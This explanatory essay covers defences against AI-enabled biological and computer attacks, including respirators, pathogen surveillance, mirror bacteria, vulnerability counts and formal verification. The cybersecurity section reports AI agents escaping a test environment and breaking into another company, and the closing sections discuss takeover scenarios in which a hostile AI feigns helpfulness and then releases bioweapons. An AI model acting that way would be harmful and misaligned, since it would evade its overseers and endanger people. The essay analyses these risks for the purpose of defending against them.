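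The plan's weak point is that it requires every worker to keep a mask on indoors and never stay at home out of fear or to look after a sick child. Real people do much less than this. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. In the villages that received surgical masks, symptomatic infections fell by about 11 per cent. Surgical masks leak much more than elastomeric respirators, and the danger was smaller than in RAND's scenario, but a laboratory factor of 200 is clearly a poor guide to protection across a whole population.

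Patel and colleagues suggest testing the full set of measures in isolated military barracks by comparing protected and unprotected groups during ordinary outbreaks of flu or Covid-19. Failure would show that the plan needs changing, but success would be only mildly reassuring because those diseases spread less easily than the imagined virus.

### Finding a virus before anyone is ill

All of this starts only once somebody notices the outbreak. HIV was spreading among people by 1959, but doctors didn't recognise the first cluster of cases until 1981, because the virus takes years to cause serious illness. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most people before anyone became seriously ill.

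Metagenomic sequencing could detect an engineered pathogen. Ordinary tests look for particular known viruses, but metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. A computer can then search for unfamiliar sequences that keep appearing or are becoming more common. Patel and colleagues designed two such systems for the United States, each of which would cost about $130 million a year. One would sequence nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day, and the other would sequence aircraft wastewater from ten international airports.

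These figures are rough. In the full study, the systems would need about 515 million reads a day from swabs and 90 billion from wastewater, but the summary that Patel and colleagues published gives 16 million and 145 billion.

The early-warning systems would be designed to raise the alarm before 1 per cent of the population had caught the virus. In the United States that is 3.4 million people, all of whom would die if the virus were as lethal as RAND assumes. If cases doubled every 1.6 days, half the population would be infected about nine days after the alarm. That might be enough time to hand out respirators from local stockpiles, but not to manufacture them.

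No country has yet shown that it can detect an unknown virus this way on a national scale. The United States already samples wastewater and arriving travellers, mostly for known pathogens. In 2025 Britain announced a system to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. This is a big step, but it would miss a virus that hasn't made anyone ill. Patel and colleagues also leave aside the problem that somebody has to decide whether to shut down a country because of a strange sequence when there are no patients.

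### What vaccines add

Vaccines protect people wherever they are, including at home and in the face-to-face conversations where room filters help least. The first mRNA vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic Covid-19 in their trials and, by one widely cited estimate, Covid vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year. The American programme to develop and buy them cost well over $10 billion, which was very cheap for what it achieved.

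The main weakness of vaccines is the delay before people get them. An effective vaccine also may not be possible, as researchers have tried for about four decades to make one against HIV without success. Patel and colleagues assume success within 130 days, which is optimistic.

The United States has cut back on the fastest vaccine technology. In 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A scientist whose laboratory contributed to the Moderna vaccine argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that Congress should restore the money and that the Pentagon should pay for standby manufacturing. The scientist has a stake in mRNA research, but the case for factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine doesn't depend on it.

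### Would Buterin's eighteenfold cut be enough?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin roughly estimates that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate notice of infection threefold, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. His range is 10 to 20, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

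For a disease with an R0 of 15, such as measles, an 18-fold cut in transmission would bring R down to 0.8. A tenfold cut, the bottom of the estimated range, would leave R at 1.5, so measles would still spread among people with no immunity.

The fourfold figure for air agrees well with the results from schools in Marche and Philadelphia, but those results apply to classrooms. If clean air covers only the places where half of transmission occurs, that half falls to a quarter of its previous level and the other half continues as before, which leaves 62.5 per cent of the original transmission. Clean air then reduces transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.

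Isolation has the same problem. Cutting transmission threefold means preventing two-thirds of it. If only 60 per cent of people isolate, as in Buterin's story set in 2042, isolation prevents 40 per cent of transmission (60 per cent of two-thirds), which cuts it by a factor of about 1.7. The table shows the effect on a disease like measles and on one like the original Covid-19.

| Assumption | Air | Isolation | Immune boost | Total cut | R if R0 is 15 | R if R0 is 3 |
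|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's estimate | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clean air covers half of transmission | 1.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 60% of people isolate | 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Both shortfalls | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.75 |

Even the defences in the bottom row would have stopped the original Covid-19, which is a very good reason to build these defences for natural pandemics alone. But against something as contagious as measles, clean air would have to cover about 93 per cent of transmission to bring R below 1, even if the other two measures worked perfectly. Stronger lamps can't make up for places that have none. If the air were perfectly clean in half of the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission only by a factor of 2, and R would be about 1.7.

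Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't interfere with each other, and they probably do. Patients who isolate mostly stay at home, so more of the remaining transmission happens there, where few people have good filters. The other two factors are much more speculative than the one for air. Nobody has a device that can immediately detect infection with an unknown virus, and no approved treatment protects against every airborne infection. Without the immune boost, the total is 12 and R is 1.25.

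Defences that fall short of the threshold can still slow the spread. At an R of 15, one case leads to 10 million new cases in about the sixth round of infection. At an R of 2.1, reaching that number takes about 22 rounds. If each round lasts a week, the lower R delays that point from six weeks to five months, which is longer than the 130 days in RAND's plan for vaccines. The best hope against a very contagious virus may therefore be to slow it with cleaner air and respirators until a vaccine can stop it.

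Buterin's estimate is more useful as a target for buildings and tests than as a forecast. He describes his arguments as speculative and says they don't cover mirror life.

### Why have biological attacks been so rare?

All these defences could be a poor use of money if hardly anyone can or will carry out such an attack. The record of past biological attacks is mildly reassuring. A religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella in 1984, and nobody died. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks killed nobody.

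States have had far greater resources, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A contagious disease may spread back to the country that released it. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups care less about this, but CNAS attributes their limited success to the difficulty of making and using the weapons.

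AI could reduce that difficulty, so researchers have tried to measure how much it helps. In the best experiment so far, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups, with about 5 per cent of those with AI completing a core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it.

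That is evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns anyone into a capable biologist, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested beginners, not trained biologists, and its models were well over a year old by December 2026.

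Others at RAND are more worried. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could already guide motivated users. They base this on what the models can explain, but the novices in the trial struggled with the steps that follow the explanation. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". But RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that her team tested open-weight models and found that their abilities were close to those of the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

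The rarity of past attacks is therefore good evidence that they have been hard, and weak evidence that they will remain so.

### Nine layers, mostly controls

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., August 2026) sets out a strategy for events at least ten times as large as the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths, so the strategy's threshold is around 70 million. That is comparable to the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population, would be about 1.2 billion deaths.

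RAND (2026) lists nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Two are meant to detect misuse, one by monitoring how people use AI models and the other by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three are early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak.

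Of the nine measures, only early warning and rapid response count as hardening. RAND presents even these partly as deterrence, reasoning that an attacker who expects a quick response may decide not to attack. The two RAND reports complement each other reasonably well, since the 2025 study of respirators and filters covers what a country would do if all nine measures failed to prevent an attack.

RAND chose so many layers because attackers differ. A shortage of materials or information may stop one person with little money, but a state programme can get round both. A state may care more about the risk of being identified. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* adds that someone who spreads questions and purchases over several companies may look harmless to each, so the warning signs appear only when the companies combine their records.

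Several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. This is a serious weakness of the controls, because an attacker can buy materials or download a model from another country. Air filters in an American hospital work regardless of what other countries do. Some of the nine measures would take years to build, and RAND advises against waiting until the danger is undeniable.

### Mirror bacteria

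The hardest case is a pathogen that doesn't need people to spread it. One possible example is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms.

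In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems use molecules that fit natural ones to recognise and break down invaders, and many of these wouldn't fit the mirror versions. The bacteria might therefore multiply in people, animals and plants with little resistance. Most of the viruses and microbes that keep natural bacteria in check would be unable to infect or digest them. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble eating many natural nutrients, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so the scientists didn't expect starvation to stop the bacteria reliably.

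No mirror bacteria exist to test, so the evidence comes from experiments with mirror molecules and from general biology. The danger could turn out to be much smaller than it suggests. But if the danger is real, pushing R below 1 would not help, because people would catch the bacteria from soil, dust and outdoor air, where they would go on multiplying even if no patient infected anyone else.

Some defences would still work against mirror organisms. Filters trap particles by size and movement, and ultraviolet light and heat damage mirror molecules as well as natural ones. A few antibiotics have no handedness, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Vaccines would be harder to develop, because the immune system has to process a piece of a pathogen to build immunity to it. Ordinary sequencing would miss mirror DNA because it relies on natural enzymes.

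Patel and colleagues calculated how clean indoor air would have to be for people to survive the first year inside. In their extreme case, mirror bacteria eventually become as common in outdoor air as all natural bacteria are now, at about a million per cubic metre. They assumed an average of 10,000 per cubic metre over the first year, and that a single bacterium is enough to infect. A person breathes about one cubic metre an hour, or 8,760 in a year, so indoor air would have to be roughly 100 million times cleaner than the air outside.

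Sealed buildings could come close to that in principle. Pumps would push in filtered air so that any leaks flow outwards, and people would sleep and eat in smaller shelters inside with a second set of filters. Workers would have to go out in sealed suits. A good powered hood cuts what its wearer inhales by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, but on RAND's figures the wearer would still reach the exposure limit after one to ten hours outdoors per year. If infection took a thousand bacteria rather than one, workers could stay out a thousand times longer, and the job would look far more manageable. RAND recommends building and testing prototypes, and doesn't claim that the designs would be sufficient.

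Shelters also can't cover the world's farms and forests. People who survived the year would come out to find the bacteria still there and perhaps many of their crops and animals dead. Mirror antibiotics might save patients and some livestock, but nobody knows how to remove a microbe from a continent's soil.

This is why the scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but gave up that goal. In 2024 they thought that making one would take at least a decade, large investments and several technical advances, so there was still time to stop. They did not ask for an end to work on mirror-image drugs, which can't reproduce and may last longer in the body than natural ones.

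## What has AI done to attack and defence in computer security?

Computer security offers much more direct evidence than biology, because attackers and defenders already use capable AI against each other, and companies and governments count some of the results. The case for biological defences rests mostly on models and small trials, since nobody has made mirror bacteria and no terrorist has caused a pandemic. Software also ought to be fairly easy to defend, because a developer who has fixed a flaw can copy the fix to a billion machines for almost nothing.

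### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the developer in private. The developer confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a fix, called a patch. Researchers usually keep the flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Somebody then publishes it with a number from an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The flaw stays dangerous on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

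An attacker has less to do, needing only to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders may even find the flaw for them, because comparing a program before and after a patch often reveals what was fixed. Every patch therefore starts a second race, between attackers writing an exploit and owners installing the patch.

Attackers are getting faster at exploiting software flaws once they are published. Among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from publication to first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to data from VulnCheck, an American company that sells data on software flaws, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). But the share of these flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell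 from 29 to 23 per cent. One explanation is that AI has so far helped attackers more with exploiting flaws that defenders have announced than with finding secret ones, though six months of data is too little to confirm it.

AI speeds up some stages much more than others. It can scan code and write exploits very quickly. It can also draft patches, but someone who knows the program usually has to check them. AI speeds up installation the least, because owners have to restart machines that people are using and accept some risk that the update will break something. They also have good reason to test updates first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries.

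### A catalogue of advantages

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine advantages that writers have claimed for defenders and nine for attackers, and asks how AI might change each. A few have little to do with technology, such as the risk of arrest or retaliation that hackers face. The table shows eight advantages that AI could affect more directly.

| Advantage | Side | What AI might change |
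|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the system | Defence | Small organisations could set up their systems as well as large ones do |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defence | AI can read records that people have no time for, but attackers may learn to deceive it |
| Defenders can use all the computing power they can afford | Defence | They can run larger models than an intruder can run unnoticed |
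| Defenders outnumber attackers and share discoveries | Defence | Sharing gets easier, but so does becoming an attacker |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Defence | Months of preparation could shrink to days |
| Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal | Attack | AI agents could seize brief opportunities without waiting for orders |
| Defenders have to keep systems running | Attack | AI could test updates, so that owners install them sooner |
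| Defenders need more approvals | Attack | Faster tools mostly help whoever can start using them at once |

Defenders have an advantage in computing power. A defender can scan a gigabyte of its own software with the largest model it can afford. An intruder who ran such a model on the victim's machines, or sent the gigabyte elsewhere for scanning, would risk setting off an alarm. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can download the code and study it on their own computers.

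Defenders also know their own networks less well than you might expect. Rob Joyce, who led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, said in 2016 that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. His team knew what was actually installed, which could differ from what the defenders had intended. AI could help defenders a lot just by keeping an accurate list of their organisation's computers.

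There is already some evidence that AI makes attacks faster. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. The break-in took hours and would probably have taken people weeks, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Defenders who rely on noticing intruders before they do damage now have much less time.

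Lohn doesn't add up the eighteen advantages, and concludes that AI will help each side in some ways. The result may also depend on how good the AI is. Moderately skilled AI would help the many organisations that have no security staff. Specialists generally believe that the best hackers can get into anything eventually, so attackers might still win often if both sides had AI as good as the best human experts. But that belief assumes there will always be another flaw to find.

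### What AI can find and fix

The cleanest test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Because the organisers knew where the flaws were, they could count the ones the systems missed, which is impossible with ordinary software. Together, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

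Attackers who had the same systems and found the same 54 flaws could exploit the 11 that the defenders found but failed to patch. A single team would have done worse than all seven combined, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of inspection. But AI has improved greatly since 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. An AI that is good at finding flaws for defenders is also good at attacking. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

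Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
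| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one reported flaw in eight. Anthropic notes that a patch doesn't mean many users have installed it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217, with 15 added since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more flaws, which would mean they had fixed about 4 per cent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's own total is higher, at 629, because it also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to the report. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how many patches exist, but on either count most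 of the flaws still need fixing.

The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes these to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That would be embarrassing for the project but fairly good for defence, because it suggests that several defenders are finding the same flaws an attacker would find.

Finding flaws now takes much less effort, but checking them is still slow work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, his project decided that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones, while nine still awaited a decision. This is consistent with the 94 per cent of findings that outside firms confirmed, because maintainers can now ask for reports that nobody has reviewed. Volunteers then have to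 do the reviewing.

By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic's reports averaged between seven and eight for each of the 680 projects, so a single maintainer fixing the flaws one at a time would need about 15 weeks, which is a lot to ask of someone who has another job.

Companies with large security teams have done much better. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update of its Chrome browser in July 2026, 401 of them found by its own staff, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's open-source ledger covers only a small part of the whole effort, the part with the fewest people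 to do the work.

### Flaws found, flaws exploited and harm done

The number of published software flaws (CVEs) doubled in 2026. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 on 14 November, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but some of it comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some databases have added old records.

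A rise in this number is not bad news in itself, because the flaws were already there and developers can fix only those they know about. The share of flaws that attackers use matters more, and VulnCheck puts it at a steady rate of about 1.4 per cent.

If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, the number exploited doubles too. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). It counted 884 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Most of the increase seems to be recent. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 80 a month, which leaves more than 850 for the next four and a half months, about 190 a month.

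Some of this may come from better detection, and a flaw can be added to the list long after attacks on it began. Still, the change is large enough to weaken the optimistic reports from the summer. In July the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that advanced AI was more likely to favour defenders. The 1.4 per cent figure is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the number of published flaws can grow for clerical reasons.

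Many attacks don't need a software flaw. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used sets of AI agents that others had built to test defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These agents got in through leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that some of the attacks put services out of action or breached systems.

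Three weeks earlier, in its annual review, the NCSC had warned of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale, although AI had not created new ways to attack, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. It is hard to prove that a particular attack used AI. The security company Sophos (2026) could show that one group had used it only because the group left its tools on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

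Figures for serious harm are the weakest. The NCSC dealt with 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), down from 204 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025). This 60 per cent fall may reflect a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents, and the later year ended just before the rise in attacks.

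| What the figure measures | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found: CVEs counted by CVE.ICU | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Flaws exploited: VulnCheck's list | 884 in 2025 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Speed of attack: VulnCheck's median time from publication to first use | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of the year |
| Serious harm: nationally significant incidents in Britain | 204 in the year to August 2025 | 80 in the year to August 2026 |

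There is therefore very good evidence that AI has multiplied the number of flaws found, and decent evidence that attacks have increased since the summer. There is no evidence yet of a matching rise in disasters.

### Organisations that fall behind

The weaknesses behind the autumn attacks all have well-known remedies, such as changing a default password. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why so many organisations don't use them. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as the big technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that have old software, few security staff and other priorities. A government survey of British businesses found that only 32 per cent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 per cent had given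 staff any security training in the past year.

Neglect like this can be a reasonable gamble. There are far more vulnerable companies than skilled hackers, so a company with little to steal will probably escape attention. Suppose an attack on such a company has a 5 per cent chance of earning a $40,000 ransom. The attack earns $2,000 on average, so it isn't worth a week of skilled work that costs $3,000. But one of the AI Security Institute's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with a leading model. At that price, attacking this company and thousands like it would be very profitable.

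Murphy and Stone also point out that investigators often identify hackers by human habits, such as reusing the same code, and that the threat of prison has deterred some would-be hackers. Attacks carried out by AI may contain fewer such clues. And since AI lets attackers write exploits sooner, a trailing-edge company that caught up with today's best practice would still be too slow. Murphy and Stone expected these companies to invest more only after suffering serious damage. The attacks of autumn 2026 closely resemble what they predicted, though nobody has shown that the victims were mainly trailing-edge organisations.

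The victim of an attack doesn't bear all the harm either. If criminals steal a shop's customer records, the customers suffer much of the harm, so the shop has too little reason to pay for protection. This is a standard argument for regulation, and it applies even more strongly to hospitals and water companies.

Old equipment is harder to deal with than old habits. Many supermarkets control their refrigeration with a box called the XWEB, and its manufacturer, Copeland, has issued no patches for it since March 2026. Saboteurs attacked refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets, and French investigators found XWEB controllers among the equipment that had been broken into. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in one XWEB model, including one that gives an attacker complete control with a single request and no password. Opportunists with no link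 to the sabotage first tried to use the flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American database. With no patch to install, a shop can only take the box off the open internet and plan to replace it.

AI could in principle give every small organisation an expert defender. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks the obstacles are mostly organisational. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he says defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers can, because an agent that shuts down the wrong machine may do as much harm as an intruder. He suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as advising a person, and wants more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk.

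Organisations like these probably benefit most from protection that needs no decision from them. A browser that updates itself protects a careless user about as well as a careful one. Many small companies also rent their computing from large providers that handle much of the security. But Murphy and Stone note that companies add enough software of their own that they still need to invest something in security.

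### Could defence win in the end?

There is still a serious case that defenders will eventually win. Any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, and Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests defences, told IT Brew (*Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly*, 2026) that defenders have a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers get equally good models. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, when attackers haven't seen it and users don't have to install a fix. If they find nearly every flaw at that stage, better AI does little for attackers, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws.

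Developers can go further with formal verification. They write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests, so an attacker can't find an input that makes the program break its specification.

The drawback has always been the labour. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took some 200,000 lines and around 20 person-years of work. At the same ratio, an operating system with 50 million lines would need more than a billion lines of proof. AI can now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so the human labour required should fall a great deal.

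It also isn't necessary to verify a whole system. If a small verified core keeps its parts apart, a flaw in one part can't spread to the others. DARPA tested this on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. Professional hackers started with full control of a less important part of its computer system and couldn't break out to interfere with the flight controls.

An easier step is to remove strangers' access to code they don't need. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 large open-source projects for such code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, people who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code, even though the feature was switched off. A redesign put about 20 per cent of the code out of their reach. This protects against every flaw in that code, including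 those nobody has found.

The first difficulty for this optimistic case is that a proof is only as good as its specification. Researchers had proved important properties of WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could still read some traffic by tricking a device into reusing an old key. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover when a device should install a key. AI can help by looking for odd cases that a specification allows, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

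Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, made public in 2018, let programs read data they should not have been able to, because of the way processors save time by guessing what to do next. Developers could reduce the danger with software updates, some of which slowed computers, but a full repair needed new chips. Lohn points out that attackers risk less than usual when they share news of a hardware flaw, because defenders can't quickly patch it.

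People will also keep making mistakes, and a thief with the right password can get into even a perfectly verified system. Good design can prevent some of these mistakes. Passkeys, which the NCSC promotes as a replacement for passwords, keep a secret on the user's device and work only with the genuine website, so a user can't be fooled into typing the secret into a fake one.

Finally, developers keep adding flaws, and much of the world's software will stay in use for decades. Suppose developers add 1,000 flaws a month and defenders remove 10 per cent of all existing flaws each month. The total settles at 10,000. If AI doubles both the number of new flaws and the rate of removal, the total is still 10,000. Defenders gain only if the rate of removal grows by a larger factor than the number of new flaws, or if AI writes safer code than people do. Official counts may not show whether defenders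 are gaining, because AI also writes short-lived programs whose flaws never get a CVE number. For devices like the XWEB controller, the rate of removal is close to zero, whatever AI can do.

Defence could therefore quite plausibly win eventually for browsers, phones and large cloud services, whose makers have the staff to fix flaws and can update them automatically. This is much less likely for hospitals, factories and water systems, at least until they replace equipment that nobody can patch. A computer attack could also do the most physical harm in these places.

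### When the fix can't be copied

Physical defences also cost more to reproduce than software. A patch that is written for $50,000 and reaches a million computers costs five cents per computer. Putting a $70 home-made air filter in each of a million rooms costs $70 million, and somebody has to carry each filter in and keep replacing its parts. Better AI may design a better filter, but people would still have to pay to make, install and maintain each one.

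Physical attackers usually have to pay for every copy too. Russia has to build each drone it sends, while a criminal can send the same malicious program to a million computers. So having to pay for each copy doesn't by itself favour either side in a drone war, but it's a much bigger problem for defenders against pathogens, which copy themselves.

Physical defence has an advantage over patching because it can reveal less to attackers. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, whereas a terrorist would learn almost nothing about how to make a virus from the published design of an air filter. Governments can therefore promote filters openly without starting a race to use the information first.

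Computer security also suggests that slow adoption is likely to hold back physical defence. Even when a software fix is free, many owners take weeks to install it or never do, so a plan that relies on every landlord choosing to buy air filters will probably leave many buildings without them. Building regulations that require clean air would work more like automatic updates, but for years they would still miss most old buildings, the physical equivalent of the supermarket controllers.

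Software defenders also get constant practice from thousands of real attacks a year. Most of these do limited damage, and defenders improve their systems after each one. A country can't learn about engineered pandemics that way, so it would have to rely on ordinary flu seasons, drills and deliberate tests, such as the barracks trials that Patel and colleagues proposed.

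## Could a hardened world withstand a superintelligent attacker?

Flu seasons and drills can prepare a country for attackers who are about as clever as its defenders. But a hostile superintelligence would plan better than anyone trying to stop it and, as O'Keefe pointed out, might not need breathable air. It could also appear helpful for years, until people relied on it to design and run their defences.

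The attacker may not need to be much cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of merely human ability could win if there were enough of them, and that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run hundreds of millions of copies.

### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 controls both the American and the Chinese economies. It spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

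Buterin expects slower progress, but in *My response to AI 2027* he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that people with such technology would probably also have wearable devices that make and inject treatments for new infections, and sequencing that catches a silent virus before it reaches everyone. He also argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

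This is a fair criticism of the story, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is on the defenders' side. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028. Nearly all new technology would then come from AIs with the same hostile goals. These AIs could cure cancer without producing the technology needed to stop their attack.

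### When would a partial defence deter an AI?

Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. He hopes the risk of partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, doubt that deterrence would work on an AI outside human control. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they point out that sanctions, legal liability and even force may not deter an AI that can copy itself and secure its own power supply. That is a good objection to threats of punishment, but Buterin's deterrent relies on making attacks likely to fail, which gives even an AI that fears nothing a reason to avoid them.

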